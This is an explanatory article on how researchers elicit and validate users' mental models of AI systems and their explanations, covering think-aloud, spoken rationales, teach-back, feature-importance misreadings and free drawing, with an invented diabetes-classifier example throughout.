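# Eliciting and validating users' mental models of AI systems and their explanations

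## What a mental model of an AI system is and what it means to validate one

A mental model of an AI system is a person's internal representation of how the system works, which they use to make sense of what it does and to predict what it will do next. Psychologists developed the idea to explain how people reason, and researchers on computers and other devices took it up in the 1980s. It is now also used in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to their users. Researchers there care what users believe because they want to find out whether an explanation has taught anybody anything, and because some wrong beliefs are harmful. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal from September 2026 (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), gives the example of a user who thinks that an AI coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which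 tells a version-control program what to leave out. That user may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

Elicitation means getting a person to express a mental model in a form that others can examine. Validation means assessing how far to trust the result. Both depend on how one defines a mental model, and psychologists have used the term for two rather different things.

### Two meanings in psychology

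In Johnson-Laird's *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010), a mental model represents one possibility, and its structure corresponds, as far as it can, to the structure of what it represents. Suppose a woman learns that either the market improves or she cannot retire, and then learns that she can retire. On this account, she pictures two possibilities, rules out the one in which she cannot retire, and concludes from the other that the market improves. People have trouble with more than three models at once. *What are mental models?* describes a forerunner of the idea, the psychologist Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events.

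These models are temporary sketches in working memory. *Mental Models, Psychology of* (Gentner, 2002) distinguishes them from people's lasting knowledge of a domain such as electricity or home heating, which people also use to understand, reason and predict. Most studies of AI users examine this lasting knowledge.

In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter, Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people mix up similar devices, and that a model need not be technically accurate as long as it works for its owner. He had watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. They pressed CLEAR several times before a new problem on every type of calculator, though only the four-function type needed clearing at all. The habit worked because one rule covered every calculator. One user called a similar habit with the ENTER key "just a superstition".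 Researchers who elicit mental models should therefore expect gaps and contradictions, and be a little suspicious of a record that has none.

### Whose model, and of what?

Much of the confusion about mental models is about whose model is meant. In their report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, Carroll and Olson already complained that different authors used the term for models with different owners and different objects. An imaginary medical AI that classifies whether a patient has diabetes, taken from *How to Answer Why* (Schrills and Franke, 2020), helps to keep these apart. Norman writes *t* for the target system, here the classifier, and builds the rest of his notation on it.

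- The user's mental model, *M(t)*, is what a patient or nurse believes about the classifier.
- The reference model, *C(t)*, is a description of the real classifier, or an expert's account of it, against which a researcher compares the user's beliefs. Schrills and Franke use the name "physical model" for the system's actual functioning.
- The researcher's written version of the user's model, *C(M(t))*, is a transcript, a diagram or a set of rules. Norman insists on keeping it apart from *M(t)*, because it is a model of a model.
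- The computer's model of the user has no symbol in Norman's scheme. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, reserve the term "user model" for it. A tutoring program has one when it estimates what a learner knows and picks the next exercise accordingly.

The reference model deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Schrills and Franke concede that researchers cannot always extract the real workings of a system or explain them in a form people can follow. Researchers then have to use an expert's account instead, and when a user and the expert disagree, the expert may be wrong. Carroll and Olson's report also distinguishes descriptive models of what users know from prescriptive models of what they should know. A full technical description of the classifier is a poor prescriptive model for a patient. How much of that description matters depends on the target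 user group, the people the system is intended for. Patients checking themselves at home need less of it than the engineers who maintain the classifier.

### Three kinds of error

Schrills and Franke name three ways in which a user's model can depart from the system's real workings.

An element can be missing. The classifier takes account of the time at which somebody requests the diagnosis, because meals affect blood sugar. A user who does not know this will get some predictions wrong. An irrelevant element can also creep in. Schrills and Franke give no example of this, but a user who believes that the classifier considers the patient's surname, when it does not, would be one. Finally, the user can have the right elements and relate them wrongly. In their example the user assumes that the AI assesses blood glucose differently in diabetics than in healthy people, although the training data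 may have contained too few diabetics for that. (It is a slightly awkward example, since who is diabetic is exactly what the classifier has to work out.)

The number of correct predictions a user makes does not show which of these errors the user has made. Two users can both get six patients out of ten right when one has never considered meals and the other has their effect backwards, yet they need different explanations. The format used to record a user's mental model also limits which errors can be found. By Schrills and Franke's analysis, a plain list of elements can expose missing and irrelevant ones, undirected links between elements can also expose some of the wrong relations, and only directed links, which show what influences what, can expose all three kinds of error. They argue this from the logic of the formats. Their short paper has no data, though it sketches a test in which users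 choose the rules they think the AI follows.

### How it behaves and how it works inside

A nurse may have noticed that the classifier treats the same glucose reading differently after lunch without knowing that the time of the request is one of its inputs. She has what researchers call functional knowledge, of how the system behaves, but no structural knowledge, of how it works inside. Definitions of the two vary slightly. In *From Use to Oversight*, by Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), a functional model covers how to use a system, and a structural model adds how it works. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a review of 88 studies by Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), found that researchers look for more than these two kinds, since some studies treat users' models as analogies or as pictures of the AI as a kind of person.

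Older research on devices found structural knowledge useful. Gentner cites an experiment by Kieras and Bovair in which people with a causal model of a simulated device operated it more accurately, and diagnosed its faults better, than people who had only learned the procedure. Rismani and colleagues expected structural knowledge of an AI writing assistant to have similar benefits. They showed 48 people with little experience of such tools one of two videos, then had them write a cover letter under time pressure. One video explained only how to use the assistant, and the other also explained how it works. Some of the assistant's suggestions contained deliberate spelling and grammar mistakes. People who had seen the video with the structural explanation understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues think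 this may reflect overtrust.

This result calls for some caution. The difference was reversed in the pilot with eight people, where 22% of the suggestions the functional group accepted contained grammatical errors, compared with 11% in the structural group. It is also not obvious that knowing how a language model produces its next sentence helps much in spotting a typo. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that people with a more accurate mental model will use a system better.

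### The model of the explanation

Users of explainable AI also form beliefs about the explanation itself, and these can be wrong independently of their beliefs about the AI. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) trained two simple models on a real diabetes dataset and showed 200 people four types of explanation. One was the feature-importance chart, a common type in which a bar beside each input shows how much that input affects the AI's output. For each type, participants judged one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it could not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

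One statement was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, and the correct answer was "cannot infer". For one of the two models, a logistic regression, the researchers had computed each bar from the absolute value of the model's coefficient, which removes its sign. A long bar therefore shows that BMI matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. Feature importance was among the explanations people understood best and also among those they over-interpreted most. People who over-interpreted were more confident than those who saw the limits. Xuan and colleagues chose transparent models so that the explanations would match them exactly, which rules out a faulty explanation as the cause. It is harder to rule out that some participants answered from what they already knew about weight and diabetes and hardly looked at the bars.

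LIME and SHAP, two widely used techniques for explaining single predictions, can produce similar-looking charts whose bars mean different things. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a LIME score estimates how fast the prediction changes when the input changes, while a SHAP score is the part of the prediction that the input accounts for. A patient who sees a long SHAP bar for glucose and concludes that a small drop in glucose will greatly lower her predicted risk has interpreted it as a LIME score. In *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, Collaris and his colleague Hilde Weerts told Cursor, the Eindhoven university magazine, that many of the data scientists they interviewed also had mistaken expectations of what feature importance techniques do.

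Redrawing the chart does not necessarily help. Collaris and colleagues ran two experiments, with 546 people in total, to compare plain bars with waterfall plots, which line the bars up end to end to show how they add up to the prediction. Waterfall plots did no better, even on questions about how the bars add up. For explanations that highlight words in a text, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that irrelevant features, such as a word's length, affect how important people think the word is.

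Researchers therefore need to ask users two sets of questions, one about the AI and one about its explanation. If a user sees an explanation and then mispredicts the AI, she may have a wrong model of the AI or may have misread the explanation. A researcher who asked only about the AI cannot tell which.

### What validation can mean

Hoffman and colleagues describe the general question of validity as whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. Here that is *M(t)*, which nobody can inspect, so all the evidence is indirect. Researchers mean at least five different things by "validating" an elicited model.

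The most basic form of validation is checking that the written version of a mental model matches what the person thinks. Asking people directly is a natural start, but Gentner warns that they often cannot put all their knowledge into words. A question can also have face validity, meaning that it appears to measure what it is meant to measure, and still produce inaccurate answers. For example, "How well do you understand the classifier?" is plainly about understanding, but people overestimate their understanding of complex systems.

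A researcher can also show the record to the user and ask for corrections. This works well for catching the researcher's misreadings but less well for catching other errors, because the user may accept a diagram that is neater than anything she had in mind, or learn the model from the diagram while checking it.

Convergent validity is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same thing. If a nurse mentions meals in an interview and also draws them in a diagram, the researcher has more reason to think that meals are part of the nurse's mental model. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because one method may have elicited knowledge that the other missed.

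Stability on repetition, where the same person gives the same model a week later, is an ambiguous sign of a good method because mental models themselves shift. Gentner describes novices who explain a towel drying in the sun one way and a puddle evaporating in a completely different way, without noticing any connection. If an interviewer asked about the towel on Monday and the puddle on Friday, a good method would look unreliable. The first session may also have changed the model. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later review by Hoffman's group, cites a good deal of evidence that explaining something to oneself improves understanding of it. Psychologists use the term reactivity for a change in thinking or performance caused by measuring it.

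Predictive validity is how well the elicited model predicts what the person goes on to do. It is probably the most demanding test. Gentner reports an example from Gentner and Gentner's work on electricity. Some people think of current as water flowing through pipes, and others as a crowd moving through a hall with gates. The water model makes it easier to reason about batteries, and the crowd model makes it easier to reason about resistors. A questionnaire sorted people by the model they held, and each group did better on the problems that its model should have made easier. The elicited models predicted people's mistakes as well as their successes, as a record of someone's beliefs should.

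An elicited model can describe a user's beliefs accurately even when those beliefs are wrong about the system. Kempton's study of home heating, which Gentner also describes, is an example. From interviews, Kempton derived two models of the thermostat. In one, it sets a target temperature, which is correct for most household systems. In the other, it works like a gas pedal, so that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. Thermostat records from households fitted both models: some families changed the setting twice a day, and others moved it up and down constantly, which used a lot of fuel. Kempton took the records from another researcher's study, so they are better evidence that householders hold these two models than that he interpreted any one interviewee correctly. Still, the gas-pedal model predicted how some households used their thermostats, even though it is false about furnaces.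 Elicitation succeeds when it accurately records a wrong belief, and such a record is often its most useful result because it shows a designer what to fix. Checking whether the belief is correct requires a separate comparison with the reference model.

### Four families of method

Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods of elicitation into four families. The right-hand column applies each to the diabetes classifier.

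| Family | What the person does | With the diabetes classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-led talk | Answers interview or open-text questions | Tells an interviewer what the AI considers before it decides |
| Participant-led talk | Thinks aloud, or teaches the system back to somebody | Talks freely while going through patient files with the AI |
| Structured judgments | Rates statements or predicts outputs | Says whether the AI will classify a new patient as diabetic |
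| Artefacts | Draws freely or sorts cards | Draws glucose, meals and diagnosis, and joins them up |

Think-aloud means speaking one's thoughts during a task without being asked to explain them. A spoken rationale is a reason that a person gives aloud for an action, their own or the AI's. In retrospection, the person describes their reasoning after the task, often with a replay to remind them. This can resemble either think-aloud or a spoken rationale, depending on whether the participant or the researcher directs the talk. In a prediction task, users say what the AI will do in a new case. In a diagramming task, they draw concepts and the relations between them. Each pair of concepts with its relation, such as "meals raise blood sugar", is a proposition that a researcher can check against the reference model.

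Sanchez and colleagues point out that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. Interviews rely on people being able to say what they believe. Prediction tasks don't require this, but they do rely on the researcher having picked cases that reveal the belief.

Fuzzy cognitive maps (FCMs) are not in their list, but they fit more than one of its categories. An FCM is a directed graph of concepts in which every causal link has a weight from -1 to 1. A nurse might draw an arrow from "recent meal" to "blood glucose" with a weight of 0.6, and another from "blood glucose" to "classified as diabetic" with a weight of 0.8. The map is an artefact, each weight is a structured judgment, and a researcher who builds the map from an interview transcript relies on researcher-led talk. Because the links have a direction, an FCM meets Schrills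 and Franke's condition for exposing all three kinds of error. The weights also record how strong the user thinks each influence is.

A researcher can also run an FCM as a simulation by switching on "recent meal" and computing the effect on the diagnosis. Norman thought that people run similar simulations in their heads, but that their ability to do so is severely limited. A computer doesn't have this limitation, so it may follow the arrows in the nurse's map to a conclusion that she would never have reached herself.

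## Think-aloud, spoken rationales and explaining the AI back

Most attempts to elicit a mental model begin by asking the user to talk. A nurse can think aloud while she works with the diabetes classifier, give her reasons for a decision after making it, or explain to a new colleague how the classifier works. These methods make different demands on her memory, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how much to trust each one.

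### Running a think-aloud session

A think-aloud study needs a task that people can do while voicing their thoughts. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, point out that a doctor who said every diagnosis she considered would frighten the patient, so researchers give doctors written cases instead. A study of the diabetes classifier could likewise give the nurse patient files with the AI's output attached.

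The researcher tells the participant to keep her mind on the files and say whatever she is thinking, without explaining it to anybody. This is difficult because people, especially students, expect to have to explain themselves, so Ericsson and Simon recommend warm-up exercises, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Someone who understands the instruction will mutter "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "seven twenty" (the last two are 24 × 6 and 24 × 30). A listener could hardly follow this, which suggests that the speaker is voicing her thoughts rather than explaining them.

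*Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training* (2020), a study of 20 competitive golfers, notes that some researchers have mixed the traditional guidelines with examples from the task itself. This is risky in a study of mental models, because a researcher who demonstrates by saying "I suppose it's looking at her glucose" suggests a belief about the AI to the participant.

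During the task, the researcher says as little as possible. If the nurse goes quiet, saying "keep talking" is enough. If the researcher asks "Why do you think it did that?", the nurse starts explaining the AI's behavior instead of just saying what she is thinking.

Afterwards, researchers transcribe the recording word for word, including unfinished sentences, and divide the transcript into segments of one thought each. Coders then label each segment using a written scheme. Ericsson and Simon base their transcript analysis on a task analysis, which sets out the different ways a person could do the task. In a study of mental models, the labels might distinguish beliefs about what the AI considers from predictions, reactions, and numbers read off the screen.

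Two people code the same segments independently, and the researcher works out how well they agree. The raw percentage is too flattering, because coders who both use a label rarely will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 segments states a belief about the classifier. Each says yes to 30 segments, and they agree on 84 of the 100. If they had picked their 30 at random, they would have agreed on about 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.62, which is decent, though the coders still disagree on 16 segments. Kappa measures only whether the coders read the transcript alike, so two coders who share a wrong idea of what nurses mean by "it knows" can still score very well.

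### Reporting thoughts and explaining them

The rule against explaining comes from a theory in *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), which is based on memory research. People can reliably report what they are attending to at that moment because it is in short-term memory. How reliable the report is depends on how much work they have to do to turn it into speech.

At Level 1 of Ericsson and Simon's scheme, people say a thought that is already in words. At Level 2, they have to put something else into words, such as a mental picture. At Level 3, they have to do extra thinking to produce the report. People who have to give reasons are at Level 3, and so are drivers who have to call out every hazard, because they must keep checking whether what they see counts as one. Ericsson and Simon predicted that talking changes people's thinking only when it makes them attend to something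 they would otherwise have ignored, which happens at Level 3.

Their later article describes how explaining changes a person's thinking. She has to spell out compressed thoughts, find words the listener will understand, and correct herself when she is unclear. She drifts towards more orderly ways of solving the problem because they are easier to describe. Her performance often changes, usually for the better. This is useful in teaching, but it makes it harder to measure how she normally thinks. A nurse who has to justify every agreement with the classifier may start checking the time of each request, which she never does on an ordinary shift. The researcher will then record a better mental model than the one the nurse uses at work.

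### When people get their own reasons wrong

People may not even know their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments.

In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the average share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given an answer, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could remember nearly all the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers, but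 these reports did not match the real effects. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than the pair could have influenced.

In the best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them.

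Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about plausible causes. Their answers are right when the real cause is also an obvious one. The best evidence is that people who had only read a description of an experiment gave much the same answers as people who had taken part. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises a later experiment by Johansson and colleagues that supports a similar conclusion. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

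Nisbett and Wilson were more careful than some people who cite them. They conceded that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. Ericsson and Simon replied that most of the studies had asked for information that participants never had in memory. Some questions came too late, and others in effect asked people why they had behaved differently from participants in another group, a comparison they had never made. Similarly, a shopper in the stocking study who never thought about position would have no memory of position to report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) draws a related distinction between the causes of a decision and the process of deciding, and argues that introspection is about the process. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it offers little help to a researcher who wanted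 to know the causes.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) cites work by Morris and colleagues and Cash and colleagues in which people accurately reported how much weight they gave different attributes in a decision.

Nisbett and Wilson's warning applies to questions like "Why did you accept the AI's diagnosis?" *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) applies it to people who rate AI responses. Someone who says she chose a response because it was helpful may be describing her impression accurately without identifying the features of the text that go with it. But if a researcher asks "How does the AI decide?", a nurse can answer from her general theory of what causes what, because the researcher wants to learn her theory about the AI. The remaining risk is that she made it up when she heard the question.

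### How much thinking aloud changes performance

Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that explaining one's thoughts will change performance but thinking aloud will not. Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who talked during a task with people who did it in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than those who stayed silent. Every kind of talking tended to make tasks take longer.

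That strongly supports the distinction, even considering that one of its inventors helped to test it. But an average effect near zero can hide differences between groups. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) found that interruptions, but not time pressure, changed how thinking aloud affected people's success and speed at breaking codes. Its effect may therefore also differ for people who are often interrupted at work, such as nurses on a ward.

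Performance is also an indirect measure here. If a nurse gets as many patients right when talking as when silent, talking probably didn't disturb her much, but she may still have left out things she relied on. The meta-analysis therefore answers the worry about reactivity but leaves Nisbett and Wilson's worry about accuracy largely unresolved.

### Spoken rationales and the Frogger studies

A spoken rationale is Level 3 by definition, because the speaker has to give a reason. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) used such rationales to try to make an AI explain its moves as a human player would. The AI played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river.

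Twelve people from three continents recorded themselves talking as they played a game, uploaded the videos to a transcription service and matched their remarks to particular moves, which produced 225 pairs of moves and reasons. The researchers used these pairs to build a grammar that could generate a reason for any situation in the game, then trained a neural network to translate situations and moves into such sentences. On three maps with different numbers of obstacles, the network's sentence matched the correct grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time. Always choosing the most common rule would have been right 17% to 20% of the time. Another 53 people then ranked three robots that moved identically but expressed themselves differently. They were more satisfied with the robot that gave reasons than with the one that only announced its moves, and least satisfied with the one that displayed numbers.

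In the follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) built the collection of reasons into the game. After every move, the game paused for ten seconds and turned on the microphone for the player to explain the move, and software transcribed the explanation. Players could correct the text, reuse a reason when they repeated a move, and step through a replay of the whole game at the end to edit their explanations. The researchers trained two versions of the generator on more than 2,000 explained moves from sixty players. One version used only the seven-by-seven block of squares around the frog, and the other used the whole board.

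Another 128 people watched videos of five moves and rated three rationales for each: one from the generator, one picked at random from the players' explanations, and one that three researchers had agreed was the best human explanation. They judged how much each rationale made them confident in the character, seemed human, justified the move, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. Both versions of the generator scored above the random rationales on all four measures and below the best human ones. In a final study of 65 people, most preferred the rationales based on the whole board. The paper's tallies are 48 to 15 for confidence, 46 to 17 for a robot that has made a mistake, and 45 to 18 for one that has done something unexpected.

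Ehsan and colleagues call their procedure think-aloud, as does *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), which describes the same way of collecting data. The procedure does not meet Ericsson and Simon's definition of think-aloud, because players stop after each move to explain it. This does not harm the project, which aimed to produce explanations that sound human. Both Frogger papers state that the rationales need not reveal how the agent actually decides.

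The players' explanations record how people justify their own moves in Frogger. They don't by themselves measure what any user believes about an AI, and treating them as evidence about mental models of AI would do harm.

The ratings do not fill this gap. Raters reported whether a rationale had helped them understand the agent, which does not show that they understood it. The moves in the videos came from human players, so there was no AI decision for raters to understand correctly or incorrectly. One rater described judging a rationale by whether it gave the reasons he or she would have given. A high score for understandability may therefore mean only that the rationale matched how the rater would have played.

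Spoken rationales can elicit a user's mental model of an AI if the user explains the AI's action instead of her own. For example, a nurse might say that a classifier labeled a patient diabetic "because of the glucose, and it's four hours since lunch." She has stated two beliefs, that the classifier uses glucose and that it uses the time since the last meal, and a researcher can compare both with the reference model.

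### Looking back at an AI's decisions

Asking for reasons during a task disturbs the task, so researchers often wait until it is over, when people may have forgotten some of their reasons. Ericsson and Simon recommend asking soon afterward and about particular occasions. A question like "How did you do these tasks?" encourages people to piece together a general account from whatever they recall. Replaying the task helps, and so does asking questions in a fixed order.

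*After-Action Review for AI* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives people who have to assess an AI agent a set order of steps to follow. It adapts the after-action review, which some military organisations use to go over what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. The person watches the AI play a strategy game in stretches. At each stop, she says what she thinks should happen next, watches what the AI does, describes it, and tries to work out why, with the AI's explanation in front of her. In two qualitative studies, participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts, and they considered the agent from a wide range of perspectives. Some explanations showed what the agent expected to happen later in the game, and participants used them to catch the agent's false predictions.

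The follow-up, *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* by Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, compared the procedure with an unstructured assessment, using participants who already knew this kind of game. Those who used the procedure found more of the agent's faults and located them more precisely. On average, they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault.

*Measures for explainable AI* lists both studies as examples of retrospection and of answering questions while thinking aloud, which is reasonable because the review happens between stretches of play. The method is an impressive way to get people to understand an AI, but as a measurement it has the drawback that Ericsson and Simon would expect. People who have to predict, describe and explain at every stop will notice things they would otherwise have missed, so their answers at the end show what they can work out with help. Their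 answers at the first stop are the best guide to what they believed beforehand.

### Explaining the AI back

In a teach-back or self-explanation task, the user explains the system as if to somebody who has never seen it. The researcher might ask a nurse to tell a new colleague how the classifier reaches a diagnosis, and let her finish before asking anything. The researcher then focuses follow-up questions on the steps she skipped, such as how the classifier gets from a high glucose reading to "diabetic".

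Teach-back is good at reducing false confidence. Rozenblit and Keil named the problem in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science: An Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, write out step by step how some of them worked, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell. People had mistaken familiarity with a device for knowledge of how it worked. Ratings fell much less when people had to recall facts, describe a procedure or retell the plot of a film, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the drop.

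Explanations of AI can create the same illusion. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik et al., 2021) studied this with 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers online. The study is also part of Chromik's dissertation, *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (2021), on explainable AI for people without technical training. Participants saw a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP explanations for single predictions and had to infer from these how the AI behaved in general. Their ratings of their own understanding fell once the researchers examined that understanding, so the first ratings alone would have made the explanations look more effective than they were.

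What the user said between the two ratings is better evidence than the more modest second rating, but it still needs careful interpretation. *Measures for explainable AI* warns of "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect a simple but misleading account. A nurse who learns that the classifier treated two similar readings differently might say that one was probably a typing error, and keep her theory. People also invent connections. In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue that when an explanation of a language model is incomplete, users fill the gaps from their own understanding of language and can draw false conclusions about the model. This is a position paper, but the risk is easy to see when a task rewards a fluent story. It helps to ask after each claim whether the user saw it happen, read it in the explanation or is guessing.

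Explaining a system also teaches the person explaining it, so when a researcher uses teach-back before and after a training course, some of the improvement will come from the first teach-back rather than the course. To separate the two effects, the researcher needs a second group that does both teach-backs without the training.

### Asking what an explanation means

Questions can also reveal how people read an explanation, provided the researcher already knows how it could be misread. For *Characterizing Data Scientists' Mental Models of Local Feature Importance* (2022), Collaris, Weerts and colleagues first identified properties of feature importance techniques that could lead people to misinterpret the scores. They then asked 34 data scientists in industry what they expected such scores to mean, and found that the answers did not always match the techniques' assumptions. A survey of 34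 people is better evidence that a misreading exists than of how common it is. Because the respondents were professionals, lack of training in data science cannot be the whole reason for the mismatches.

An interviewer can do the same with the diabetes classifier by pointing to a long SHAP bar beside "glucose" and asking the patient what it means. The answer "Glucose matters a lot" fits nearly any reading of the chart, so she then asks what would happen to the prediction if the glucose reading were slightly lower. A patient who says the risk would drop sharply is reading the SHAP bar as if it were a LIME bar. If the interviewer had asked only whether the chart was clear, the patient would probably have sincerely said yes.

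### What talk captures and what it misses

Talking lets people bring up things the researcher never thought to ask about. An hour of thinking aloud might reveal a nurse's belief that the classifier uses surnames, which a rating scale about glucose, weight and age would miss. Choi and Arguello (2026), in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, add that the comments show what a person is experiencing in the moment, including goals, difficulties and feelings. Researchers can therefore see when a belief appears and what prompted it.

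What people say as they act can also agree closely with what they do. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which people stated a rule for sorting cards and then placed each card. Dulany and O'Connell examined the results and found that people put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials. Card sorting has simple rules that people hold in mind as they work. A nurse's beliefs about an AI are seldom so tidy, so this rate is closer to the best case than to what one should expect.

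The omissions are harder to deal with. People say less when the work gets difficult, which is often when a researcher most wants to hear from them. They also report little about steps that practice has made automatic, so an experienced user may know more about an AI than a beginner but say less. In an experiment by Rommetveit and Kvale, also in Ericsson and Simon's review, a boy learned to predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a wrong description. A prediction task would have shown knowledge that the interview missed. The interview also recorded a belief that he probably didn't hold until he was pressed.

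Typing is not a perfect substitute for speech either. Ericsson and Simon cite a study by Silveira in which the number and kind of responses differed markedly when people had to write them down. Writing seemed to make people evaluate and censor their ideas. A cheap open-text box in an online survey is therefore not equivalent to a think-aloud study.

In the invented transcript below, a nurse thinks aloud as she goes through one patient's file. The researcher has split her words into segments for coding.

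| Segment | Label | Proposition |
|---|---|---|
| "Glucose one-sixty" | Reads from the screen | None |
| "that's high, so it'll say diabetic" | Prediction, with a belief about the AI | High glucose leads to the classification "diabetic" |
| "oh. It says no" | Reaction | None |
| "half past one, she's just had lunch" | Belief about the patient | Lunch raises glucose |
| "so it must know about lunch" | Belief about the AI | The classifier takes account of meals |

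Six seconds of speech yield three propositions, and a researcher could check how many of them also appear in an expert's account. The coder still has to make judgments. The nurse never said that lunch raises glucose, but the coder added that link because her remark makes little sense without it. A stricter coder would leave it out, which would lower kappa.

In the last segment, the nurse seems to have formed her belief while the researcher was listening, to account for a result that surprised her, so it would be a mistake to report it as something she brought to the session. The belief is also vague, because "know about lunch" could mean that the classifier takes account of meals only through the time of the request, which is correct, or that somebody enters each patient's meals into the system. A nurse who believes the second will wrongly expect the classifier to allow for a late lunch.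 The researcher should ask her how the classifier would know, but only after the last file, because the question may well prompt her to check the request time in all the remaining files.

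## Diagrams, concept maps and card sorting

Visual methods are attractive mainly because they make people specify details they can leave vague in speech. A nurse who says that the classifier "must know about lunch" doesn't have to say where it gets that information. If she draws the classifier, she has to decide whether the arrow starts at "time of request" or at a list of meals that somebody has typed in. Drawings and card sorts can also be easier to compare across people than transcripts.

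The methods differ mostly in how much the researcher supplies. In a free drawing, participants get little more than a blank sheet. In a concept map, the researcher also gives them rules about boxes and links, and in a card sort, the researcher provides the ideas to be sorted. Supplying more makes the results easier to compare but makes it harder to tell which ideas the participant already had.

### Free drawing

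The researcher gives the participant paper and a prompt, such as "draw how the classifier reaches a diagnosis". The participant decides what to include and whether to draw a flow chart, a doctor or a brain. She then explains the drawing aloud, because few such drawings make sense on their own.

Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler (2020), in *Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems*, used free drawing to study users' mental models of Netflix's recommender system. They interviewed ten regular users aged 19 to 31 for about an hour each. Participants talked about their experience of Netflix, then thought aloud while looking for a comedy on their own accounts. Next, they imagined that the film had disappointed them and tried to let Netflix know. The interviewer then asked how the system works. Finally, participants drew their own image of Netflix however they liked and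 explained it. Two researchers coded each transcript independently and then analysed it together.

All ten participants described how Netflix collects data, infers a profile of the user, compares users or items, and generates recommendations. Their accounts otherwise differed a lot. Six were technical, with process diagrams and data flows, and four used metaphors. One man drew a monster that offered films on its many tentacles. Another drew a hungry black box that ate user data and excreted recommendations.

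The shared process may partly reflect the interview questions. Before anyone drew anything, the interviewer had asked which data Netflix uses and what happens to the data to generate recommendations. Anyone who answers those questions in order has already described data going in, some processing, and recommendations coming out. Having participants draw first would have better tested whether they think in these steps unprompted. Ngo and colleagues also chose participants for contrast rather than at random and, as they acknowledge, cannot say how common each kind of model is.

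The drawings often didn't match what the same people had said. One woman described the four steps in her interview and used terms like "IP address" and "database", but she drew Netflix as a house. Ngo and colleagues first classed her as a technical participant and later as a metaphorical one. Another woman said that Netflix looks for films of a similar genre, but her drawing showed nothing about the content of films. Leaving something out of a drawing is therefore poor evidence that a person has no belief about it.

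Drawing skill may explain some of these mismatches, since a house is easier to draw than a comparison between two user profiles. The study did not measure this skill, so this is a guess. Researchers can reduce the problem by telling participants that boxes and words are fine, and by coding each drawing together with its explanation. They could also ask for a practice drawing of something familiar, such as a kettle, because participants who draw it fancifully will probably draw the AI that way too.

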